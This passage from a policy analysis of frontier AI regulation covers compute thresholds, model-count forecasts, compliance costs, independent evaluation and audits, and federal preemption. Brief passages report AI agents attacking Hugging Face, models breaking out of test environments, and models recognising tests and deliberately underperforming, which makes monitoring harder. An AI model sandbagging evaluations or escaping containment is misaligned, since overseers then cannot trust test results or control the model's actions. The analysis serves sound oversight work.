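- A small software firm adds 10^24 FLOP of training to someone else's model, which took 4 × 10^25.

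| Company | EU AI Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's June framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big laboratory | Systemic-risk duties | Full duties | "Large" or "very large", depending on spending | Covered |
| Research laboratory | Systemic-risk duties | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Open-weight start-up | Systemic-risk duties | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Software firm | Probably no systemic-risk duties | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

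Only the big laboratory has duties under all four. Its revenue passes the FRONTIER Act's $5 billion figure within a year, but its tier depends on its AI spending. At $4 billion over three years, it would need an annual audit but not a licensed evaluator.

The research laboratory spends far more than most start-ups will ever raise, yet neither American measure covers it, because its model used half the compute of their threshold. If its next model used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, both would cover it, but impose only their lightest duties because it has no revenue. Anthropic's framework would already cover it because of its research spending.

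The start-up has systemic-risk duties only in Europe. Publishing the weights would not remove them, because the EU's exemption for open models does not cover models with systemic risk. The start-up could argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission would have to agree. Two real examples of such companies are Mistral, which is French, and Inflection, an American start-up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimates that Mistral trained Mistral Large 2 with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Inflection reported 1.0 × 10^25 for Inflection-2.

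The software firm added only 2.5 percent to the original training compute, far below the one-third at which the EU generally presumes a modified model is a new one. Even the combined total of 4.1 × 10^25 is below the American threshold. If the original model had taken 2 × 10^26, SB 53 would still not cover the firm, but the FRONTIER Act is less clear. It counts the original training run as well as later modifications, without specifying who must have carried out the original run. It also defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained a model using enough computation to pass the threshold, so the software firm is probably exempt. Congress could clarify this by adding a sentence to the bill.

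### What a threshold of 10^25 would change

The start-up and the research laboratory both have models between 10^25 and 10^26, but a lower American threshold might not affect them equally. In Anthropic's framework, every duty depends on a company-size test as well as the compute threshold, so the lower threshold would cover the research laboratory but not the start-up.

The same change to SB 53 would have a different effect, because California's revenue test applies only to the heavier duties. AB 1, a California bill introduced on December 7, 2026, would lower SB 53's compute threshold to 10^25, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If the bill left the revenue test as it is, the start-up would have only the basic reporting duties, which are light.

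A second California bill from the same day, SB 27, uses spending instead of revenue. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), its limits on AI research would apply to a company that had trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous 12 months, including staff pay as well as computation. This test would cover the research laboratory if enough of its $2 billion counted as frontier research, but not the start-up or the software firm.

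Lifland and colleagues support the bill but worry that companies could avoid the spending test, because only research on models above 10^25 FLOP counts towards the $1 billion. A company that spent $900 million on those models and $600 million on smaller ones would be exempt. As smaller models improve, companies would give up less by moving research to them. Counting all AI research spending, as the FRONTIER Act does, would prevent this without affecting a start-up with a budget of $50 million.

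The accuracy of Sacks's warning that Anthropic's October draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley therefore depends on whether the draft kept the framework's company-size test, which is unclear. Anthropic said the draft represented the framework, which suggests it kept the test, but Sacks's complaint suggests he saw no adequate limit. Without the test, the open-weight start-up would have the same duties as the big laboratory.

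### How many models pass each threshold

If a law has no company-size test, the number of companies it covers depends on how many train large models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models above each threshold developers will have released by the end of each year to 2028.

They first projected the world's total computation for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of the past growth in training compute, 6.3-fold a year, and another forecast of growth in AI computation, 3.4-fold a year, which they gave three times as much weight. They then assumed that developers would use 40 percent of the total to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. Finally, they divided this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023,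 for example, the largest model used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and models within a factor of ten of it accounted for about 90 percent of all training compute.

They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table shows the middle result and, in brackets, the range that contained 90 percent of the results.

| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
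| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Sacks puts the frontier at about 10^27 FLOP. On this forecast, a threshold at that level would cover about two models at the end of 2026, and possibly none.

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 through 2023, and the actual counts all fell within its ranges. But they had built the method from data that included those years, which weakens the test. Their forecast also differs from the number of models the EU will regulate. It includes some models that will never be available in Europe, as well as video generators, which the AI Act may not treat as general-purpose models. It leaves out companies that modify existing models, and its data cover only models that are widely used, highly cited or otherwise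 notable.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started from investment in the largest training run and reached a similar result. It projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. By the start of 2030 it expected more than 200. The two forecasts are not fully independent, since both rely on Epoch AI's database.

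These forecasts are hard to check against the present because the newest entries in Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP date from mid-2025. The list has 33 models, plus 22 that Epoch could not rule out. That fits the forecast of 45 by the end of 2025, but the list is too old to test the forecast for 2026. Only two of the 33, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative.

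Many of the entries are estimates. When a developer had published too little, Epoch AI often estimated training compute from the model's test scores. In trials on models with known training compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Kaplan said that outsiders had typically overestimated Claude's training compute, so the forecasts for 10^26 may be too high. In December 2026 the data scientist Hannah Ritchie asked companies to publish the figures (Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*). Companies already know them, so publishing them would settle the count at almost no cost.

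The list is more useful for counting companies. About a dozen developers made the 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. If developers keep averaging nearly three models each, the 77 models forecast for the end of 2026 would come from about 28 developers, and the 165 forecast for the end of 2028 from about 60. The top of the forecast range for 2028, 306 models, would mean about 110 developers. Some would be in China and elsewhere outside the United States. The number of developers could be higher if the average falls as training gets cheaper and newcomers release their first large model, but even a law with no company-size test would cover far less than "most of Silicon Valley".

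Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest model. If a law covered every new model within a factor of ten of the largest one so far, it would apply to about 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. Regulators could plan their staffing around that steady number, and start-ups would not come under the law just because computing got cheaper. But the law might exempt a model as capable as one that officials had found dangerous two years earlier.

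### What training and compliance cost

Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison (2025)). From comments like this, Epoch AI estimated that the training took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Taking the cost as $30 million gives

- about $3 million to $27 million for a model at 10^25 FLOP;
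- about $30 million to $270 million for a model at 10^26 FLOP.

The ranges are wide and depend on Epoch AI's assumptions about the price of computation, because Epoch calculated the FLOP figure from the cost. SB 1047's minimums of 10^26 operations and $100 million still fall within them. The hypothetical start-up's model would have cost about $9 million to $82 million, so a company could exceed the European threshold with one good round of venture funding.

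There is no comparably solid figure for the cost of compliance. The fixed cost of $2 million a year used earlier to illustrate Sacks's argument was invented, and the real cost could be several times higher for a company that has to build its own biosecurity team. The table therefore shows how much two possible costs would matter to each company, including one that only just qualifies as "large" under the FRONTIER Act.

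| Company | Compared with | At $2 million a year | At $10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big laboratory | $6 billion revenue | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| Research laboratory | $2 billion research spending | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Smallest "large" developer | $333 million AI spending | 0.6% | 3% |
| Open-weight start-up | $60 million revenue | 3% | 17% |

Even the higher figure is small compared with what the first three companies earn or spend, but it could determine whether the start-up trains such a model. Better estimates would therefore matter most in Europe, where the start-up has the systemic-risk duties. The American laws don't currently cover the start-up, and if AB 1 changed that, a report on each model would cost much less than a full programme of evaluations.

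The money cost also excludes penalties, which would be harsher for small developers under the FRONTIER Act than under the California law it would displace. California penalizes only large developers for missing documents and unreported incidents. The federal bill would let the government seek up to $1 million per violation from a frontier developer in any tier, with each day counted as a separate violation. A start-up with a model above 10^26 operations that published its report 30 days late could owe up to $30 million, which is half its annual revenue if it earns $60 million a year. A court might impose far less, but Congress could protect such companies by tying the maximum penalty to revenue, as Anthropic's framework proposes.

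## Who tests the models and who can stop a release

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had all accepted some kind of outside check on their models. They disagreed about who should do it, how thorough it should be, and whether officials should be able to act on a bad result. In July, some of them took sides on a Massachusetts bill that would require outsiders to test the largest developers' models several times a year.

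### The Massachusetts proposal

On July 24, 2026, the Massachusetts Senate passed AI rules as part of a much larger economic development bill. The rules would require leading developers to get an independent review of their models' catastrophic risks at least once every 120 days. No state has yet adopted such a requirement, according to Ryan (2026) in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development.

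The Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment Senator Rush offered the day before, sets out the details, and its main terms match accounts of the bill the Senate passed. A large developer would publish a risk report at least every 180 days, covering the models it offers to others and any internal model that is materially more capable. Within 30 days of each report, the developer would engage an evaluator to make its own assessment of every type of catastrophic risk. The evaluator would also examine whether the models could automate AI research and state whether it disagreed with the developer's conclusions.

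If a developer publishes a risk report only every 180 days and starts an evaluation within 30 days of each report, those evaluations will be at least 150 days apart. To meet the 120-day limit between evaluations, the developer would need another one in between, or about four a year. If it published three risk reports a year instead of two, it could meet the limit with three evaluations.

Anthropic endorsed the Massachusetts proposal, much of which resembles the company's June framework. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". His colleague Brian Peters explained the company's support at a Boston event that Anthropic sponsored (Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*). Peters said AI companies "should not be grading their own homework",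 so an independent evaluator should verify their safety claims and the government should have the power to act. The proposal provides for independent verification but does not give the government that power.

OpenAI opposed the provisions, warning that frequent reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the attacks legislators fear. It also wanted states to follow the Illinois law so that developers would face one standard. Inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion," its head of US state policy, Donnie Fowler, told Ryan.

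The amendment's text gives little support to the warning about delay. It ties evaluations to the calendar and to risk reports, not to releases, so a developer could release a model between two evaluations. Evaluations might still delay releases indirectly, because the specialists preparing a new model would also have to answer the evaluator's questions. But OpenAI's own June blueprint would delay releases more directly, since a developer would have to wait until CAISI finished testing or missed its deadline.

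OpenAI's concern about inconsistency is more serious. If five states each required four evaluations a year and refused to accept one another's, a developer would need 20 a year. States could avoid this by accepting the same report.

Google opposed the provisions too, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, which summarizes reporting by The Information. Google may have objected because Massachusetts would have state rules, immediate testing of models and published findings, and Google had asked for the opposite of each in its June policy paper. The advocacy groups Encode and Secure AI Project sided with Anthropic.

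The bill may never become law. The House passed its version 148–2 on July 8 without any rules on frontier AI, and six legislators have been negotiating a compromise since July 30 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). One of them, Senator Barry Finegold, sponsored the AI provisions. Governor Maura Healey, who would have to sign the compromise, did not include them in her original proposal.

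Any bill that does not reach the governor by January 5, 2027 expires, and legislators must start again. The House majority leader, Michael Moran, said in November that he did not expect them to finish all 13 outstanding bills (Lisinski, 2026, *Lower your expectations*). In early December the bill was still in negotiation. Its lead House negotiator, Aaron Michlewitz, said that some bills might fail, while his Senate counterpart, Michael Rodrigues, expressed optimism.

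### Auditing a company and testing a model

Illinois's SB 315, which both OpenAI and Anthropic supported, requires large developers to undergo the yearly audit that OpenAI would prefer. The requirement begins on January 1, 2028, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety framework and makes the disclosures the law requires. Massachusetts would require a similar audit as well as the evaluations.

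An audit and an evaluation can reach different conclusions about the same model. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to ask each new model 200 questions about pathogens and to add safeguards if the model answers more than 120 correctly. One model answers 110 correctly. An auditor can confirm from the records that the developer asked the questions, scored the answers honestly and followed its rule. An evaluator would also ask whether the questions measure the danger well, and might give the model research tools and several days to plan an experiment. If the model then gave expert help with a weapon, the evaluator would find it dangerous even though the developer had passed its audit.

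The Massachusetts amendment reflects this difference. Auditors and evaluators would both get unredacted documents, but only evaluators would be entitled to use the developer's most capable models.

Fowler compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection that checks the brake lights and windshield wipers. He said the Massachusetts evaluations would be more like taking the engine apart and putting it back together. But an inspector can check only the lights and wipers because the manufacturer had to meet detailed safety standards before selling the car, and frontier models have no such standards yet. Taking an engine apart also keeps the car off the road, whereas customers could keep using a model throughout an evaluation.

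Audits still serve a purpose that testing cannot. PYMNTS mentions an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as background to the bill. An evaluator might find that a model can break out of a test environment, but an auditor is better placed to find out whether the company's staff followed the rules meant to contain it. The Massachusetts audit would also cover internal controls, including whether the executives responsible for safety have enough authority to do their jobs.

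The FRONTIER Act would strengthen audits by having a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for the frameworks that auditors check. The official would have to set them within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. In the example, the official could require a better test than 200 questions.

### Voluntary testing by federal agencies

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), took the opposite approach to Massachusetts. Government agencies test the models, and developers decide whether to take part. The order states that it does not authorize any compulsory licence or approval for releasing a model.

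The order applies to models that cross a capability threshold. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of what models can do in cyberspace. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". This approach avoids the weaknesses of compute thresholds, but outsiders cannot check a classified threshold, and a developer may have to ask the government whether its model has crossed it.

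A developer that takes part can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government helps choose those partners, which might include companies that run critical infrastructure and want to fix their software before attackers can use the model. A May draft allowed up to 90 days of government access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

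The large developers have agreed to voluntary tests. Their existing agreements with CAISI cover biological and chemical weapons as well as cyberattacks, according to DWT (2026). The order's threshold concerns only cyber abilities. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not be a covered model, though CAISI could still test it under one of these agreements.

Voluntary access works best when a developer expects a good result or wants help with a problem it has already found. Officials learn the least about developers that fear what testing might reveal, because those developers can refuse access.

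### Licensed evaluators and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would give the main role in testing to government-licensed private organizations, which it calls independent verification organizations. Only the very largest developers would have to retain one.

To get a licence, an organization would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it would keep its methods up to date, and how it would get developers to correct weaknesses. The U.S. House bill text requires Commerce to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that its whole plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on issuing and revoking licences.

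Commerce would have to revoke the licence of a verifier that misled it, lost its independence, ignored its own plan or failed to keep up with the technology. A verifier would also lose its licence if the models it had verified proved too risky, unless it showed that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act.

The bill gives the Secretary of Commerce, not the verifiers, emergency power to suspend or restrict a model. The power applies only to an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as one that is "present or impending". A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Officials could therefore act before an investigation was complete, but not over a troubling test result that fell short of showing an imminent catastrophic risk.

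Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of independent verification organizations, and FAI, a technology think tank, support the bill. None of the large developers appears to have endorsed it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry had complained about the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft. In their own proposals, Anthropic and Microsoft accept a government power to stop a release, while OpenAI would not give CAISI that power.

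| Measure | Who checks what | How often | Can officials stop a release? | Companies' positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Senate bill | Auditors check conduct; evaluators test models | Yearly audit; evaluation at least every 120 days | No | Anthropic for; OpenAI and Google against |
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditors check conduct | Yearly from 2028 | No | Anthropic and OpenAI for |
| June 2026 executive order | Federal agencies test cyber abilities | Up to 30 days before release to partners, if the developer agrees | No | Five large developers already had CAISI agreements; some in industry wanted a shorter period |
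| FRONTIER Act | Auditors check conduct; licensed verifiers assess the largest developers' precautions | Yearly audit; verifier reports at least every six months | Yes, if catastrophic risk is imminent | No clear endorsement from a large developer |

### Who pays the evaluator and who chooses it

Evaluators need funding, and developers have most of the money. The Massachusetts amendment would let a developer pay an evaluator market rates if no public or pooled fund existed, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. It would also bar the evaluator from depending financially on the developer. Before starting work, the evaluator would have to disclose to the attorney general its funding and any other recent work for the developer.

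Those two rules on money will be hard to reconcile in such a small market. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected only five to ten American firms to develop frontier models. An evaluator that earned its income equally from four of them might have to dismiss staff if it lost one over a harsh report. Somebody would have to decide whether getting a quarter of its income from one company made it dependent. Disclosure would tell the public about this financial pressure but wouldn't remove it.

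A common fund would solve more of the problem, because the evaluator's income would no longer depend on pleasing one company. The amendment requires the attorney general to provide or arrange such funding, but only if legislators appropriate the money. Philanthropists are another possible source, though they can have views about AI too. Fathom, which does not test models itself, relies on them and refuses donations from frontier laboratories.

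Clean funding would not end the evaluator shopping that Anthropic warned about in June. Licensing sets a minimum standard, but a company can still hire the most lenient licensed firm. FAI argues that private verifiers bring competitive incentives as well as expertise. That competition may improve the tests when a developer needs a convincing report to win over banks or governments, because the developer may then pay for rigour. A developer that only needs to satisfy a legal duty has reason to buy the cheapest report.

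The FRONTIER Act's rule on revoking licences would discourage leniency, since a verifier that overlooked a serious weakness could lose its whole business. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient firm might keep its licence for years because nothing had gone wrong. Verifiers might also protect themselves by filling their reports with warnings, which would make it harder for officials to notice the important ones.

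Massachusetts would rely more on reputation. The attorney general could rate evaluators on the rigour of their analysis and their record of finding real problems, and each evaluator would have to publish its report within 30 days of giving it to the developer. Outsiders could then see whether a company had moved to a more lenient evaluator after a critical report. The proposed rating criteria also include feedback from developers. This could undermine the ratings, because an evaluator might be marked down for good work that angered its customers.

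Assigning evaluators at random, which Anthropic suggested in June for high-stakes cases, would prevent this kind of shopping most directly. The Massachusetts amendment does not include random assignment. Random assignment would be easy to combine with a common fund, since the same office could collect the money and assign the evaluators.

### Whether government should do the testing

Testing whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon may require secret information about how such weapons work, and giving that information to several competing private evaluators would itself be risky. Federal agencies already have the information and the people cleared to use it. This is one of OpenAI's main reasons for preferring CAISI to the states, and it is a good reason for tests of weapons and some cyber abilities.

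Access to state secrets matters less for checking how a company monitors its own agents or who can copy its model's weights. Those checks require long familiarity with the company and expertise in computer security. OpenAI's blueprint divides the work roughly this way, while Microsoft would leave the evaluations to the government.

Government testers may also have their own interests. The June order directs agencies to use covered models for cyber defence, and it lets the NSA, an intelligence agency, decide which models are covered. An agency that wants a model for its own work may judge its risks differently from one whose only job is testing. Publishing the results would help outsiders notice this, but the order classifies the tests. Private evaluators who published their findings would be a useful check on both the government and the developers.

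### What access testers need

Under the Massachusetts amendment, developers would have to give evaluators "all materials reasonably necessary" and reasonable answers to their questions. Developers could also impose security rules, such as making evaluators work on company premises and restricting their notes and copies. There are sound reasons for such rules, since a stolen model or a detailed record of how a model designed a pathogen could do great harm.

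Rules that protect a developer's secrets can also weaken the evaluation. If evaluators cannot take away a record of what the model did, nobody else can check their analysis, and they may have to rely on memory when the developer disputes a finding. A secure room that the developer provides but does not control would protect the secrets while letting a second evaluator examine the same evidence.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal may hide an ability that someone could recover by removing the safeguards. To measure that ability, evaluators often need a version that doesn't refuse, which customers never see. They also need the version the developer plans to sell so they can measure its safeguards. The Massachusetts wording is probably broad enough to include both versions, but it mentions neither, and a developer could argue that one of them was unnecessary.

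Evaluators need enough time as much as they need materials. The amendment sets how often evaluations must take place but not how long they must last, so a developer could offer three days of access and call it reasonable. Legislators could prevent this by letting the evaluator state publicly that it had too little time, or by making inadequate access a violation in itself, as Anthropic's June framework proposed.

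### What happens if testing runs late

The longer each test lasts, the more testers the government needs. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies that developers will release about 23 models above 10^26 operations in 2027. If a similar number qualified for federal testing and each test took 30 days, the agencies would have about two models to test at once, on average. If each test took the 90 days in the May draft, they would have nearly six. They would sometimes have more than that, because competitors often release models within weeks of one another.

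Under the executive order, a late test hardly affects the developer, because the government's access lasts at most 30 days and the arrangement is voluntary. OpenAI's blueprint would also let the developer proceed. The limited extension that Khan suggested would suit a difficult case better than either approach.

Massachusetts avoids the question by not linking evaluations to releases. But a developer could then release a new model the day after an evaluation ended, and the public might use it for nearly four months before the next evaluation began. That delay is tolerable if the company can still withdraw the model, but the evaluator's warning would come too late for an open-weight model, because the company can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

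A law could therefore require testing before release only where a later correction would not work. Such cases would include publishing the weights of a model much more capable than any already available, and perhaps the first release of a model with a new kind of dangerous ability. Ordinary updates could wait for the next scheduled evaluation. This would remove most of the delay that OpenAI fears, because most releases are updates.

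### How far to trust the tests

The supply of evaluators is the most immediate limit. Nobody keeps an official register of qualified evaluators, and Anthropic conceded in June that no mature system of independent evaluation existed. Legislators' provisions also suggest that the supply is limited. Massachusetts would fund "nascent organizations" that want to become evaluators, and the FRONTIER Act would require Congress's audit office to report every year on the market for verifiers and their independence from the industry.

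The Massachusetts rules would create demand for 15 to 40 evaluations a year, assuming five to ten developers each need three or four. Each evaluation would have to cover several kinds of risk, from pathogens to loss of control, and few organizations can assess all of them alone. The amendment therefore lets a developer divide the work among specialists, as long as together they cover all the required risks and each states what it examined.

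The timetable would make the shortage worse. The amendment would require evaluations from January 1, 2027, but the attorney general would have a year from the act's effective date to develop standards for evaluators. For much of the first year, developers would be choosing evaluators before any official had found them qualified. Legislators could fix this by starting with the annual audit and adding the evaluations once the standards were ready.

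Government capacity is also uncertain. Khan has doubts about recruitment at CAISI, and the European Commission's evaluation unit is small. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues, defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited check to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Evaluators could use these levels to state how much confidence their work justifies, so that they do not promise more than they can deliver and a short check is not mistaken for a thorough investigation.

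More evaluators would not solve the scientific problems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reported that the newest ones are reaching the top of the range its tests can measure. If the hardest task in a test takes a human expert 16 hours and a model completes almost every task, the result shows that the model can do 16-hour tasks, but not whether it could do one that would take the expert a month. Evaluators can write harder tasks, but these take longer to design and check, and developers may release another model in the meantime.

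The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI Systems Are Becoming Harder to Monitor* (December 2026) that monitoring is also becoming harder. Evaluators can sometimes tell from a model's written reasoning whether it failed a test because it lacked the ability or because it recognized the test and held back. As that reasoning becomes less informative, they have less evidence to tell which happened.

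These problems make test results that show a dangerous ability more trustworthy than results that show none. A model that breaks into a well-defended test system has proved that it can, while one that fails may have had too little time or the wrong tools. Test results can therefore justify restricting a model with a demonstrated dangerous ability, as long as the developer can contest how serious the danger is outside the laboratory. They are a much weaker basis for certifying that a model is safe.

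The FRONTIER Act would require more than this from verifiers. To weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, they would have to estimate how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model was expected to bring $10 billion in benefits but might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.5 percent, the expected loss would be $5 billion and the model would pass, but at 2 percent the expected loss would be $20 billion and it would fail. Current tests cannot distinguish between those two probabilities, so the verdict would depend mostly on the verifier's judgement.

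## Federal preemption, lobbying and commercial interest

A company's view of a federal testing law often depends on whether it would preempt, or override, state rules on the same subject. If a federal law required one outside audit a year without preempting state law, a large developer would also need the audit Illinois will require from 2028 and any that other states added. Preemption would leave only the federal audit. A developer might therefore prefer a strict federal law that replaced state laws to a mild one that left them in place. Many safety groups, by contrast, have opposed federal rules they liked because those rules would have overridden state laws they wanted to keep.

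### The case against fifty sets of rules

Supporters of preemption say that consistent national standards would reduce fragmentation and help innovation, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. If each state set its own definitions, deadlines and tests, developers would spend time on paperwork that didn't improve safety. The White House goes further, arguing that states should not regulate AI development at all because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

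A developer can meet the main duties in all three state laws on frontier models by reporting incidents within 72 hours and undergoing the Illinois audit, so differences between the laws cause little difficulty so far. The difficulty would grow if states began to require separate tests or set different compute thresholds, though most start-ups would still be exempt. Start-ups have to deal with differing state laws mainly on matters such as chatbots and hiring software.

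A better argument for federal law is that states lack the means to run a testing system. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, notes that the Illinois law requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but gives officials no explicit power to write those standards. He also points out that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a cursory, general safety framework, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. The Commerce Department has decades of experience writing detailed rules and could set a minimum quality for such documents. This argument supports adding a federal law while keeping the state ones. Congress could set a minimum that states were free to exceed, as Amodei proposed in November.

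### The Great American AI Act draft

Congress first considered preempting state AI laws while offering almost nothing in return. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the moratorium. He then spent months looking for a Democratic partner and found Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who favoured more oversight and was alarmed by Mythos.

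A discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, published on June 4, 2026, would have given CAISI $100 million a year and required large developers to publish safety frameworks and have a licensed outside organization review their precautions every six months. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have enforced laws that apply to businesses generally and laws on how companies offer or use AI after its release.

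Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and let state attorneys general enforce the federal version. The draft would also have displaced a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by state laws into a maximum. Industry and labour groups also opposed the draft, the Washington Examiner reported.

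Bullock considered the draft the best federal plan for frontier AI so far, but concluded that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good. He starts with how courts would probably read "specifically regulating", a phrase with no settled meaning. When Congress has used comparable wording in other fields, judges have looked at what a state law does as well as what it is called. In one case, federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, so California banned the sale of certain meat instead. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because it worked as an order to the slaughterhouses.

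The same reasoning could apply to a state law that forbids companies to offer children a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The law nominally regulates the product's release, but a court might decide that it regulates development if companies can comply only by training the model differently. Bullock thought the federal draft would almost certainly displace a Texas law against developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, and might displace many states' rules on chatbots and children. The draft had no child-safety provisions to replace them.

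He worried even more about laws that states had not yet written. As models improve, legislators may need stronger rules, and states have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has. The draft could therefore freeze the rules of 2026 while the risks grew. The ban would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it, though Bullock feared the freeze might last indefinitely. Even a three-year ban passed in October 2023, when Biden issued his executive order, would have blocked all three state laws that the draft's sponsors used as their model.

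Bullock would have accepted a narrower exchange, in which federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports replaced only the state rules on those subjects. He thought most of the AI safety community would then support the bill or stay neutral.

### The FRONTIER Act's narrower terms

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan proposed something close to that exchange in the FRONTIER Act. The Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and evaluations of that risk, and incident reports. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. The ban would also cover the evaluations in the Massachusetts bill.

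The narrower version has weaknesses of its own. The preemption section of the U.S. House of Representatives text has no expiry date, whereas the June draft's ban would have ended after three years. The word "new" is also unclear, because a developer and a state could disagree about whether it covers duties already in force.

The third weakness is that the bill protects more companies from state rules than it regulates. The ban on state duties covers anyone who builds or trains an AI model, but the federal duties apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. A laboratory that spent $2 billion a year on research and trained its best model with 5 × 10^25 operations would have no federal duties, and California could not require it to publish a safety framework either. Congress could close this gap by displacing state rules only for developers that have federal duties.

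However, the bill leaves states more room than its sponsors' summary suggests. A state could arguably still ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, as SB 1047 proposed, because such a ban is not a disclosure, audit or incident-reporting requirement. Large developers would find a ban much harder to accept than a duty to publish documents. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) is more positive about the bill than Carson was about the June draft, but stops short of supporting it.

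### What OpenAI and Anthropic would accept

Under OpenAI's strategy, called "reverse federalism", states first pass matching laws, and Congress then adopts the common version to replace the state laws. This explains why the company endorsed the Illinois audits and urged Massachusetts to copy them. If Congress never acts, OpenAI still gets something close to a national standard. But the strategy leaves little room for states to go further, since a stricter law would no longer match the others.

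Anthropic set a harder condition in its June framework, saying that Congress should not displace state law unless the federal system "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, Anthropic wants preemption to cover only the functions that Congress has taken over, such as testing models or licensing evaluators, and wants courts to resolve doubts in the states' favour. A company that complied with the federal rules could still be sued under state law.

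Neither federal proposal appears to meet this condition. The Great American AI Act draft lacked a clear power to act when an outside reviewer found a developer's precautions inadequate, and the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold is ten times Anthropic's. Anthropic's leaked October draft arguably would not have met the condition either.

| Proposal | State laws displaced | What would replace them | For how long |
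|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Most laws restricting AI models and systems | Almost nothing | Ten years, later cut to five |
| Great American AI Act draft | Laws specifically regulating AI development | Frameworks, incident reports and licensed outside reviews | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties on catastrophic risk | Similar federal duties and an emergency power over models | No expiry date |
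| OpenAI's blueprint | Laws on the same frontier risks | The main state duties and CAISI testing without a veto | Not specified |
| Anthropic's June framework | Only functions that Congress expressly takes over | Rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Not specified |

### Money in the 2026 elections

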